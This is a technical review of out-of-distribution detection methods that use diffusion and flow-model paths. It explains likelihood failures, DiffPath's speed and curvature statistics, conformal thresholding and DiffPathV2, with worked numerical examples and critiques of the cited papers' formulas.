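# Out-of-distribution detection from diffusion and flow paths: how the scores work and what they measure

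## Background: OOD detection, diffusion paths and the failure of likelihood

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input comes from the distribution that a system treats as normal. It is needed because a neural network returns an answer, often a confident one, for any input of the right size, even one that resembles nothing in its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, which may confidently label an airplane as one of the two.

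One family of out-of-distribution detectors uses a diffusion model, a generative network that turns random noise into images or other data in many small steps. The detector runs an input along the model's path between data and noise, summarises the path in a few numbers, and flags the input if those numbers are unusual. These detectors do well on several standard tests, but it is much less clear what the numbers measure, or whether the detectors still work when the model's output is conditioned on other data, such as a current weather map.

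### Ranking inliers and outliers

The distribution treated as normal is called the inlier distribution. Its samples are inliers, and samples from any other distribution are outliers. In unsupervised OOD detection, the designer has only examples of inliers, because the detector is meant to catch kinds of input that nobody foresaw. The designer uses these examples to build a detection score, a single number that ranks inputs from normal to abnormal. The detector flags an input when its score crosses a threshold.

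Researchers usually test a detector on pairs of datasets. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, write "A vs B" for the task of telling samples of A, the inliers, from samples of B, the outliers. The most common pair is CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and SVHN consists of photographed house numbers. Reversing the order to SVHN vs CIFAR-10 gives a different task, which can have a very different result.

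The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector ranks a random outlier as more abnormal than a random inlier. Suppose three inliers get scores of 1, 2 and 4, and two outliers get 3 and 5, where higher means more abnormal. The outlier has the higher score in five of the six possible outlier-inlier pairs (the exception is 3 against 4), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank outliers as more normal than inliers. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can compare detectors without choosing a threshold. A working system still needs a threshold, which has to be chosen without having seen the outliers.

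Some pairs of datasets are much harder to tell apart than others. Li and colleagues separate semantic shifts, where new classes appear, from covariate shifts, where the label stays the same but the appearance changes, as when scans come from another hospital. Semantic shifts can be far-OOD, like house numbers against photographs of animals and vehicles, or near-OOD, where the two datasets resemble each other. The standard near-OOD pair is CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of small photograph sorted into a hundred classes.

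### From an input to noise and back

A diffusion model starts from a fixed recipe for destroying data. The recipe shrinks a clean input $x_0$ a little and adds Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sigma_t\,\epsilon, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = 1-\bar\alpha_t .$$

In the forward process, the noise level $\sigma_t$ rises from about 0 to about 1 as the time $t$ runs from 0 to its maximum $T$, when almost nothing of the input remains. At each $t$, the noised data have a distribution $p_t$ that is a blurred version of the data distribution.

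To undo the noising, a model needs one quantity at every noise level: the score function $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, the gradient of the log-density of the noised data. It points in the direction in which the density of noised data rises fastest. (In this literature "score" may also mean a detector's output, an unrelated quantity.) Nobody can compute the score function directly for real images, but a network can learn it through a simple exercise. Training takes a clean image, noises it with a known $\epsilon$, and has the network guess that $\epsilon$ from the result. The loss is the squared error

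$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\rVert^2 .$$

Many combinations of image and noise could have produced the same $x_t$, and the noise prediction that minimises the squared error is the average of $\epsilon$ over all of them. That average equals $-\sigma_t\nabla_x\log p_t(x_t)$, where $\sigma_t$ is the noise level and $\nabla_x\log p_t(x_t)$ is the score function. The network's noise prediction is therefore an estimate of the score function multiplied by $-\sigma_t$, so a detector that uses either one also uses the other.

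Random noising sends the same image to a different place each time. A diffusion model also has a deterministic counterpart, the probability-flow equation. For the forward process above it takes the form

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\tfrac12\beta_t\left[x+\nabla_x\log p_t(x)\right] \approx -\tfrac12\beta_t\left[x-\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x,t)}{\sigma_t}\right],$$

where $\beta_t$ sets the speed of noising. A population of samples that follows this equation has, at every $t$, the same distribution as a population noised at random; *Minimax Optimality of the Probability Flow ODE for Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the formal statement. The individual routes differ, however. Because the equation contains no randomness, each input lies on exactly one path, and a numerical solver can trace that path in either direction. Started from noise, it generates an image. Started from an image, it finds the noise from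 which the model would have generated that image, up to numerical error. Each step of a simple solver takes one pass through the network, called a function evaluation.

Detectors that use the deterministic path are sometimes called reverse-path methods, although "reverse" in the diffusion literature means from noise to data. Most of these detectors run the equation from the input towards noise, without generating anything. Heng and colleagues call this forward integration. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) accordingly groups detectors that use the noising direction as reconstruction-free, in contrast to older ones that reconstruct the input and measure how much the reconstruction differs from it.

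Flow matching reaches the same sort of equation by learning the velocity field directly, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes. Training draws a straight line between a data point and a noise sample, $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$, with $t$ now running from 0 to 1. The velocity along that line is $\epsilon-x_0$, and a network $v_\theta(x_t,t)$ learns to predict it. Generation then solves $dx/dt=v_\theta$ from noise back to data. The learned paths are generally not straight, because many training lines pass through the same point and the network can learn only their average velocity. With Gaussian noise, the velocity and noise predictions determine each other through $v=(\hat\epsilon-x_t)/(1-t)$, where $\hat\epsilon$ is the noise prediction at $x_t$. A detector designed for one type of model therefore translates directly to the other.

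The models above are unconditional and learn the distribution $p(x)$ of the data as a whole. A conditional model learns $p(x\mid c)$, the distribution of $x$ given a second input $c$, the condition. Its network receives $c$ at every step, so the same $x$ follows a different path under each condition. With a conditional model, $x$ may be unusual for an ordinary $c$, or $c$ itself may be off-support, meaning unlike any condition in training. *Diffusing Trajectory Optimization Problems for Recovery During Multi-Finger Manipulation* (2025) addresses off-support conditions. Its model generates motions for a robot given the robot's current state, and the system flags a state when the motions sampled for it have a low estimated likelihood on average.

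### The obvious detection score and its failure

Likelihood is the natural candidate for unconditional models too. If a model has learned the density of the inliers, outliers should fall where that density is low, and the negative log-likelihood should rank them as abnormal. The probability-flow equation even supplies the number. A solver carries the input to noise, evaluates the Gaussian log-density at the endpoint, and adds up the local change of volume along the way:

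$$\log p_0(x_0)=\log p_T(x_T)+\int_0^T \nabla\!\cdot F(x_t,t)\,dt ,$$

with $F$ the right-hand side of the equation. A common alternative is the evidence lower bound, which for a diffusion model comes down to a weighted sum of noise-prediction errors over all noise levels.

In 2018 this idea failed in tests on an earlier generation of models. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, an invertible network with an exactly computable likelihood, on CIFAR-10 and then measured its likelihood on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Held-out CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and SVHN images 2.389, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. An image of this size has 3,072 dimensions, so the average gap is about 3,300 bits in favour of SVHN. The same thing happened with clothing images as inliers and handwritten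 digits as outliers, and with two other kinds of generative model. A Glow trained on SVHN, however, did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

Diffusion models have the same problem. Heng and colleagues used the evidence lower bound of a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 as the detection score for CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and obtained an AUROC of 0.091. In about nine out of ten pairs of one image from each dataset, the SVHN house number scored as more normal than the CIFAR-10 photograph. Reversing the ranking would improve this result but worsen others, such as SVHN vs CIFAR-10, where the AUROC was 0.990. The AUROC was 0.105 with CelebA (celebrity faces) as inliers and SVHN as outliers, and 0.521, barely above chance, on the near-OOD pair CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100.

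*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Goodier and Campbell, 2023) appears to be an exception. It reports 0.941 for CIFAR-10 vs SVHN using a reweighted version of the bound, but its curves show a lower loss, and hence a higher likelihood, for SVHN across the noise levels. These results are consistent only if the ranking behind the 0.941 is reversed, in which case it agrees with the 0.091.

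#### Typicality

A model can give its highest density to images that it in practice never produces. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to the geometry of high dimensions. The density of a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions is greatest at the centre, but there is very little volume near the centre and much more further out. The two effects balance at a distance of about $\sqrt d$, so nearly all samples lie in a thin shell at that radius. For $d=3072$, the radius is about 55, and the log-density is higher at the centre than at the shell by $d/2$, or 1,536 natural-log units. If the centre corresponds to a uniformly grey image, that image has the highest density under the model, but the model will in practice never generate it.

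Samples land in the typical set, which contains the points whose $-\log p(x)$ is close to its average value, the entropy. On this view, an input can be abnormal because its likelihood is too high or too low. *SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) applies the definition to diffusion models and treats any single input outside the typical set as OOD.

Typicality tests have a mixed record. Nalisnick and colleagues compared the average likelihood of a batch of images with the training average. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false-alarm rate of about 1%, they flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten. For CIFAR-100, they flagged only about 20% of batches, even with 150 images in each. For a Glow trained on CelebA, the likelihoods of faces and CIFAR images peaked at nearly the same value, so no test of the average likelihood could tell them apart. A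 typical likelihood is necessary for an inlier but far from sufficient. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) adds that the typical set is hard to define beyond simple distributions, and that typicality tests had not yet succeeded for single inputs in general.

#### Input complexity

As a rival to the geometric explanation, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) argue in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* that likelihood mostly measures how simple an image is. They took images of random noise, averaged them over larger and larger blocks until a single flat colour was left, and computed the likelihood of each version under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The likelihood rose steadily, although every version was equally unlike the training data. Across a dozen datasets, the correlation between likelihood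 and compressed file size was stronger than −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10. The SVHN images, which show house numbers on plain backgrounds, compress well, and the likelihood AUROC for SVHN was accordingly 0.083.

Diffusion models have the same bias. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, found that blurring a photograph of a face always raised its likelihood, and that stronger blur raised it more. They also found that images with smaller compressed files, and so less information, had higher likelihoods, with a correlation of 97%. They calculated this from 192 samples at each of seven blur strengths, up to very heavy blur, so it probably overstates the correlation among ordinary photographs. Goodier and Campbell locate the effect at low noise levels. When the added noise is faint, the network has to separate it from the image's own fine detail, which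 is easier when the image has little detail.

The two explanations are partly compatible. Typicality explains how outliers can have too high a likelihood, and complexity predicts which images will. But typicality suggests looking for likelihoods that are unusually high or low, while complexity suggests subtracting the part of the likelihood that comes from an image's simplicity.

#### Density and its coordinates

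Under either account, density can still be useful in principle. The best possible ranking orders inputs by the ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$, the density of outliers over that of inliers. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) observe in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that if outliers are spread uniformly, the numerator is constant and the inlier density alone gives the optimal order. In pixel space, uniformly random images look like television static, which Serrà and colleagues found likelihood detects with an AUROC of 1.000. Images of house numbers are not spread uniformly in pixel space, so inlier density alone may not give the best ranking when they are the outliers.

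Li and colleagues illustrate the point with a one-dimensional example. Inliers and outliers both follow Gaussians with variance 1, with means 0 and 2 respectively. Ranking by the true inlier density is equivalent to ranking by distance from 0, and gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Ranking by $x$ itself, as a badly wrong model with its mean far to the left would do, gives about 0.92, the best achievable. The wrong model detects outliers better than the perfect one because the inlier density carries no information about where the outliers are.

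Unlike the ratio, density also depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. Järve and colleagues used this dependence by training a diffusion model on an image classifier's internal features instead of on pixels. Its exact likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.869 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, compared with 0.521 for the pixel model of Heng and colleagues. Part of the gain must come from the classifier, whose features already separate kinds of object.

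Path-based detectors work in the model's own input space but score a quantity other than likelihood. An exact likelihood calculation follows the input along a path to noise and reduces that path to one log-density. DiffPath (Heng et al.) follows the same path but records its speed and curvature.

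## How a path becomes a detection score

Detectors in this family first reduce an input to a few numbers computed from a diffusion model's outputs, then estimate how common such numbers are among inliers. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mahmood, Oliva and Styner, 2020) introduced this two-stage design before detectors used paths. Its method, MSMA, evaluates a network's score function at several noise levels without changing the input.

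### The forerunner: score-function sizes at ten noise levels

MSMA is based on the idea that outliers should have a large score function, the gradient of the log-density. This gradient equals $\nabla p(x)/p(x)$, so it should be large where the density $p(x)$ is low. The argument fails where the density is flat, because an outlier on a small local bump has a gradient near zero, just like an inlier at the main peak.

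Mahmood and colleagues illustrate this in one dimension, with inliers around $x=10$, a sparse region around 30 and a small bump around 50. Adding noise blurs the density, and stronger noise widens the neighbourhood that determines the gradient at a point. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is enough to give points near 30 a large gradient towards the inliers. Points in the bump at 50 have no such gradient even at a standard deviation of 10, and get one only at about 20. But at 20, outliers between the inliers and the sparse region have gradients as large as those of the inliers, so no single noise level works for all the outliers.

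MSMA uses ten noise levels, spaced geometrically from 1 down to 0.01 for pixel values between 0 and 1. At each level, the network estimates the score function at the image, and the method records the length of that estimate multiplied by the noise level, which equals the length of the noise prediction. Each image becomes a list of ten numbers. A statistical scorer fitted to the inliers' lists, such as a density estimate, then measures how unusual a new list is.

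Mahmood and colleagues tried three scorers, and the best one depended on the dataset pair. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, a Gaussian mixture reached an AUROC of 0.955, a normalizing flow (an invertible network that estimates densities) reached 0.967, and the nearest-neighbour distance to the inliers reached 0.991. With clothing images as inliers and handwritten digits as outliers, the mixture and the flow reached about 0.82, and the nearest-neighbour distance only 0.69. An AUROC in this literature therefore measures the combination of a network, a set of statistics and a scorer.

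MSMA also needs a network trained on the inliers, so a new set of inliers requires a new network. Heng and colleagues designed DiffPath to avoid this by using one base model for every task.

### Following the input to noise

DiffPath traces the probability-flow equation from the input towards noise. The calculation is short in the right coordinates. Divide the state by the share of the signal that remains, and measure progress by the ratio of noise to signal:

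$$\bar x=\frac{x_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},\qquad \gamma_t=\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

The equation then becomes

$$\frac{d\bar x}{d\gamma}=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

(The paper prints $1-\bar\alpha_t^2$ in the numerator of $\gamma_t^2$, which does not agree with its own definition of $\bar x$.) In these coordinates the noise prediction is simply the velocity of the path. A solver moves the state by the velocity times the length of the step:

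$$\bar x_{n+1}=\bar x_n+(\gamma_{n+1}-\gamma_n)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_n,t_n).$$

This is the update rule of DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), a common way to generate images in few steps. Running it from image to noise is called DDIM inversion. The base models have 4,000 noise levels, of which DiffPath usually visits ten. Each visit takes one function evaluation, which predicts the noise. DiffPath uses this prediction to update the state and stores it to compute its statistics later. On one Nvidia A5000 graphics card, a step took about 0.25 seconds for a batch of 256 images of 32×32 pixels, or roughly 10 milliseconds per image for a ten-step path.

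The base model in these experiments was trained on either CelebA, a dataset of faces, or ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs. Its equation is guaranteed to carry images to Gaussian noise only if they come from its training distribution. Heng and colleagues looked at the endpoints and found that it also carried house numbers and other unfamiliar images roughly to noise, although traces of the original sometimes remained. The path of such an image depends on the base model, and a model trained on the inliers would give it a different path.

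### Speed and curvature

From the list of noise predictions DiffPath computes two sums:

$$S_1=\sqrt{\sum_t\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert_2^2},\qquad S_2=\sqrt{\sum_t\lVert\partial_t\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert_2^2}.$$

Heng and colleagues motivate the scores with a Taylor expansion of the path, in which the noise prediction is the first-order term and its derivative is the second-order term. They call these the path's rate of change and its curvature. "Curvature" is a loose name, because $S_2$ measures acceleration. $S_2$ grows when the path bends, but also when a straight path changes speed. It is zero only if the noise prediction stays constant along the whole path.

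DiffPath-1D, the simplest version, uses $S_2$ alone. With the ImageNet model, it separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.856 for $S_1$.

The derivative needs some care. The noise prediction depends on both the state and the time, and both change along the path, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\epsilon_\theta}{dt}=\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta}{\partial t}+\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta}{\partial x}\,\frac{dx}{dt}.$$

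The last term would require differentiating through the network, which Heng and colleagues say would double the cost and use much more memory. They write that they drop it and keep only the partial derivative $\partial\epsilon_\theta/\partial t$, which they estimate from predictions already on the list:

$$\partial_t\epsilon_\theta\approx\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_{t+\Delta t},\,t+\Delta t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\Delta t}.$$

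The two predictions in this formula come from successive points on the path, so they differ in both state and time, and their difference estimates the total derivative $d\epsilon_\theta/dt$. Estimating the partial derivative would mean comparing predictions for the same state at two times, which would require an extra function evaluation at every step. Heng and colleagues write $d\epsilon/dt$ in their NeurIPS slides. The paper lists the missing full derivative as a limitation, but the method already estimates it, per unit of $t$ rather than $\gamma$. The formulas here keep the paper's symbol $\partial_t$.

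More steps would bring the estimate closer to the true derivative, but they did not improve detection. The six-number version, described below, had an average AUROC of 0.931 with ten steps and 0.910 with fifty. The statistic's usefulness does not seem to depend on computing the path accurately.

### Why the statistics need a fitted density

An outlier's statistic can be unusually small as well as unusually large, so a detector that flagged only large values would miss some outliers. One reason is that outliers can fall in the flat regions that Mahmood and colleagues describe. The theorem that motivates DiffPath, which the next section examines, also does not determine which of two distributions has the larger noise predictions. Finally, the base model need not have been trained on the inliers, so their statistics can lie anywhere on the scale.

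DiffPath-1D therefore fits a kernel density estimate to the inliers' statistics $s_1,\dots,s_N$. This places a small bell curve on each value and averages them:

$$\hat p(s)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{1}{h\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(s-s_i)^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

The bandwidth $h$ sets the width of the bells, and Heng and colleagues use $h=5$. A new input gets a low density if its statistic is far above or below the inliers' values. Barkley and colleagues also fit a kernel density to their statistic, instead of setting a cut-off on its value.

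The whole procedure, which the DiffPath paper gives as its Algorithm 1, has four steps:

1. Run DDIM inversion on each inlier in the training set and keep the noise predictions.
2. Reduce each list of predictions to a path statistic.
3. Fit a density to the collected statistics.
4. Compute the statistic of a new input in the same way, and return its density.

High density means normal, so the detection score is the negative of the density, and a higher score means more abnormal. The inliers are used only to fit the density, so a user can change the definition of normal by computing statistics for the new inliers and refitting the density, without retraining the network.

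### A worked example

Suppose each input is a single number, and the base model has perfectly learned a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4. At noise-to-signal ratio $\gamma$, the rescaled noised data have variance $4+\gamma^2$, and the best noise prediction is $\gamma\bar x/(4+\gamma^2)$. Start from the input 5 and take three steps, to $\gamma=1$, 2 and 3:

| $\gamma$ | State $\bar x$ | Noise prediction | Change in prediction |
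|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 1.73 | 0.23 |

At $\gamma=2$, for instance, the state is $5+1=6$ and the prediction is $2\times6/8=1.5$. If each step counts as one unit of time, then $S_1=\sqrt{0^2+1^2+1.5^2+1.73^2}\approx2.50$ and $S_2=\sqrt{1^2+0.5^2+0.23^2}\approx1.14$.

The choice of derivative also matters in this example. Between $\gamma=1$ and $\gamma=2$, the prediction rises by 0.5 along the path, but it would rise by 0.98 if the state $x_t$ stayed fixed and only the noise level rose.

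Now suppose a task's inliers are 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6. They need not follow the base model's training distribution. In this model every prediction is proportional to the input, so $S_2$ is about 0.228 times the input's absolute value. The inliers' statistics are therefore 0.91, 1.03, 1.14, 1.26 and 1.37. With a bandwidth of 0.1, the density fitted to these statistics is 1.75 at 1.14, the statistic for the input 5.

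Two new inputs, 3 and 7, have statistics of 0.68 and 1.60. The first is below the statistics of all the inliers and the second is above them. Both have a density of only 0.06, so the detector ranks both inputs as abnormal. The input 3 is closer to the centre of the base model's Gaussian than any inlier, so it has a higher likelihood under the model than all of them. A detector that flagged only low likelihoods would miss it, as would one that flagged only large values of $S_2$.

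### The sign-flip test and the six-number statistic

The one-number detector in this example cannot catch the input −5. The noise predictions for −5 differ from those for 5 only in sign, so their squares are the same, $S_2$ is again 1.14, and the detector gives both inputs the same density.

Heng and colleagues ran the same test on photographs. When pixel values lie between −1 and 1, reversing their signs turns an image into its photographic negative. With CIFAR-10 images as inliers and their negatives as outliers, DiffPath-1D scored an AUROC of 0.500, which is chance level. In the worked example, the cancellation follows from the base model's symmetry around zero. A trained network isn't exactly symmetric, but it is evidently close enough that the statistic can't separate images from their negatives.

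The remedy is to add up odd powers as well as squares. DiffPath-6D defines $\langle v\rangle_p=\sum_i v_i^p$, where $i$ runs over the pixel values, and collects six sums:

$$\Big[\sum_t\langle\epsilon_\theta\rangle_1,\ \sum_t\langle\epsilon_\theta\rangle_2,\ \sum_t\langle\epsilon_\theta\rangle_3,\ \sum_t\langle\partial_t\epsilon_\theta\rangle_1,\ \sum_t\langle\partial_t\epsilon_\theta\rangle_2,\ \sum_t\langle\partial_t\epsilon_\theta\rangle_3\Big].$$

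For the input 5 in the example, the six numbers are 4.23, 6.25, 9.56, 1.73, 1.30 and 1.14. For −5, the sums of first and third powers become negative while the sums of squares stay the same, so the two inputs now lie far apart. DiffPath-6D reached 0.994 on CIFAR-10 against its negatives.

A single bandwidth works poorly for six numbers of such different sizes, so the 6D version replaces the kernel density with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of multidimensional bell curves whose widths and orientations adapt to the data. Heng and colleagues tried several numbers of components, such as 50 and 100, and several shapes of covariance, but the paper's appendix gives no criterion for choosing among them. This matters because choosing a setting by its AUROC on the test pairs would use the outliers, which is not allowed for an unsupervised detector.

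The six sums still discard a lot of information. They add over all pixels, so they don't record where in the image a large prediction occurred. An image and its mirror image get the same six sums to the extent that the network treats them alike. They also add over all steps, so an excess at low noise can offset a deficit at high noise. MSMA avoids this second problem by keeping its ten noise levels separate. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) goes further in that direction with a method called DISC, which noises an input to many levels, reconstructs it from each, and compares each reconstruction with the input by several measures, such as pixel accuracy and perceptual quality. Its stated aim is also to avoid the limits of a single number.

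The order of the operations can matter as much as the number of statistics. The detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* takes five steps and fits a kernel density to one number per image, but its formula adds up the vectors first and takes the size of the total afterwards:

$$s(x_0)=\Big\lVert\sum_t\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\Big\rVert^p+\Big\lVert\sum_t\partial_t\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\Big\rVert^p,\qquad p=3.$$

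The paper specifies finite differences along the path in place of the derivative. Every prediction except the first and last is then added once and subtracted once in the second sum, so only the difference between those two remains. A path that bent away and came back would therefore have a measured curvature of zero. DiffPath prevents this cancellation by squaring each change before adding.

### From a ranking to a decision

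Split conformal calibration is a standard way to choose a detector's threshold using only inliers. Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret (2026) apply it to their own path-based score in *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation*. The method works for any score in which higher means more abnormal, so for DiffPath the score would be the negative of the density.

The method sets aside $M$ inliers that played no part in fitting the detector, computes their scores, and sorts them from smallest to largest. For a tolerated false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at rank

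$$k=\lceil (M+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil .$$

With 199 inliers and a rate of 5%, $k=200\times0.95=190$. The threshold is the 190th smallest score, and the detector flags any input that scores above it.

This works because a new inlier's score, if it comes from the same source as the 199 calibration inliers, is equally likely to take any of the 200 possible ranks among them. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, which has probability 10/200, or 5%. The result doesn't depend on the shape of the scores' distribution or the quality of the base model, but it does require enough calibration data. With fewer than 19 inliers, a 5% rate would require a rank higher than $M$, so no finite threshold could guarantee it.

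The held-out inliers must not have been used to fit the scorer. A kernel density estimate centers a kernel on every point used to fit it, so those points receive a slightly higher density than fresh inliers do. A threshold set on the fitting points would be too strict and would flag too many inliers as out-of-distribution.

The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. With sets of 199 inliers, the true false-alarm rate varies from set to set around 5%, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. The guarantee also assumes that later inliers are exchangeable with the calibration data, meaning that the order of collection carries no information. A new camera or a change of season can break that assumption even when the user still considers every input normal. The 5% guarantee does not apply to each subgroup separately, so one rare kind of inlier could set off the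 alarm every time.

Calibration limits how often the detector rejects valid inputs, but it doesn't guarantee how many outliers the detector catches, as Tsakonas and colleagues stress. In one of their synthetic tasks, a detector with a properly calibrated 5% threshold accepted 98% of the invalid inputs because its score, with an AUROC of 0.495, contained no information about which inputs were invalid.

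Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if outliers are rare. Among 10,000 inputs of which ten are outliers, a 5% false-alarm rate yields about 500 false alarms and at most ten correct ones. Lowering $\alpha$ raises the threshold, which reduces false alarms but can cause the detector to miss more outliers. How many more depends on how well the score separates the two groups.

### Errors in place of predictions

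*Zero-Shot Image Anomaly Detection Using Generative Foundation Models* (Abdi, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a successor to DiffPath called DiffPathV2. It keeps the single base model, the six numbers and the Gaussian mixture, but adds up the squared errors between the predicted and true noise instead of the predictions themselves. The reasoning is that a network should predict noise less accurately for an outlier. Three of the six numbers come from these errors and three from their changes between steps.

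DiffPathV2 also weights the errors by structural similarity (SSIM), an index that compares two images patch by patch in brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 where they match exactly. It computes a map of this index between the input and the sum of the noise predictions along the path, then multiplies the error at each pixel by one minus the index. This gives the most weight to errors in regions where the summed predictions look least like the input. Abdi and colleagues take these to be the regions that carry meaning.

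The equations and pseudocode for DiffPathV2 disagree in two places, so anyone rebuilding the method would have to choose between them. One equation multiplies the six finished numbers by the SSIM term, but the pseudocode weights individual pixels before adding them up. The surrounding text supports the pseudocode. The source of the "true noise" is less clear. The equations add random noise to the image, so the true noise is known. The pseudocode obtains it from DDIM inversion, which adds no random noise, so there is no true noise to compare with unless it is defined from the distance between the state and the input. If the equations are right on this point, DiffPathV2 measures how well the model denoises an image at many noise levels and is no longer a statistic of a deterministic path.

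Abdi and colleagues tested the two changes separately, with a base model trained on CelebA and twelve pairs of datasets:

| What the six numbers summarise | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | Average of 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions (DiffPath-6D) | 0.590 | 0.931 |
| Predictions, weighted by SSIM | 0.589 | 0.800 |
| Errors | 0.527 | 0.930 |
| Errors, weighted by SSIM (DiffPathV2) | 0.994 | 0.946 |

The paper reports 0.949 for the last average, but its twelve values average 0.946. Neither change helped on its own, but together they raised the average by 0.015. All of that gain came from CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, the near-OOD pair on which the other three versions scored little better than chance. The average over the other eleven pairs fell from 0.962 to 0.942, with large losses when the inliers came from CelebA.

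The 0.994 is itself suspect. When Abdi and colleagues replaced the CelebA model with one trained on ImageNet, the AUROC of DiffPathV2 on the same pair fell to 0.001. The detector still separated the two datasets almost perfectly, but it now rated nearly every CIFAR-100 image as more normal than the CIFAR-10 images it had been fitted to accept. Their reimplementation of a likelihood-based detector also flips, with an AUROC of 1.000 for the ImageNet model and 0.000 for the CelebA model. Two sets of very similar small photographs should not be this easy to separate, especially by likelihood, which did little better than chance on this pair in Heng and colleagues' test. A difference in how the experiment prepared the two datasets would explain these results better than a difference in their content, but Abdi and colleagues do not investigate this.

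## What the theory of the path supports

Heng and colleagues give two theoretical reasons why a path's speed and curvature should reveal outliers. The first is a theorem that relates the divergence between two distributions to the difference between their score functions. The second is the claim that the path is the optimal transport from data to noise. The theorem is correct apart from a misprinted weight, and the transport claim holds for Gaussians. Neither justifies the statistics DiffPath computes, which are more closely related to how hard an image is to denoise.

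### The divergence theorem

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the average of $\log p(x)/q(x)$ over samples from $p$. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. Take two data distributions $p_0$ and $q_0$ and noise both with the same recipe, so that they become $p_t$ and $q_t$. In terms of score functions, Theorem 1 of the DiffPath paper is then

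$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\|q_0)=\frac12\int_0^T\beta_t\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_t}\big\lVert\nabla\log p_t(x)-\nabla\log q_t(x)\big\rVert^2dt+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T\|q_T).$$

The last term is close to zero, because by time $T$ both distributions are nearly the same Gaussian noise.

The proof follows each distribution along its own probability-flow equation. Let $v_p$ and $v_q$ be the two velocities. Samples move but never appear or vanish, so the density obeys the conservation law $\partial p_t/\partial t=-\nabla\cdot(p_t v_p)$, and likewise for $q_t$. Differentiating the divergence and integrating by parts gives

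$$\frac{d}{dt}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\|q_t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_t}\big[(v_p-v_q)\cdot(\nabla\log p_t-\nabla\log q_t)\big].$$

Both velocities contain the term $-\tfrac12\beta_t x$, which cancels, so their difference is $-\tfrac12\beta_t(\nabla\log p_t-\nabla\log q_t)$. The right-hand side then becomes $-\tfrac12\beta_t$ times the mean squared difference between the score functions. Noise therefore reduces the divergence between the two distributions at a rate set by that difference, and integrating this rate from 0 to $T$ recovers the divergence at the start. The integration by parts requires densities that fall off quickly far from the data, which Heng and colleagues assume.

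*Interpretation and Generalization of Score Matching* (2012), which predates diffusion models, contains a similar theorem for data with added Gaussian noise. Heng and colleagues adapted their proof from *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021), which also covers the case where a network replaces one of the exact score functions. In that case, the formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence between the data and the samples from the model's random process. The bound is exact if the network's output is the true score function of some noised distribution. For samples generated with the deterministic equation, *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) shows that the divergence also involves the score function of the model's own samples, which requires a numerical solver to compute. A trained network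 satisfies the theorem's conditions only approximately.

The misprint appears when Heng and colleagues replace the score functions with noise predictions. A noise prediction is $-\sigma_t$ times a score function, so the squared difference between two score functions is the squared difference between the corresponding noise predictions, divided by $\sigma_t^2$. The correct weight is therefore $\beta_t/\sigma_t^2$, but the paper has $\beta_t/\sigma_t$ in both the theorem and its proof.

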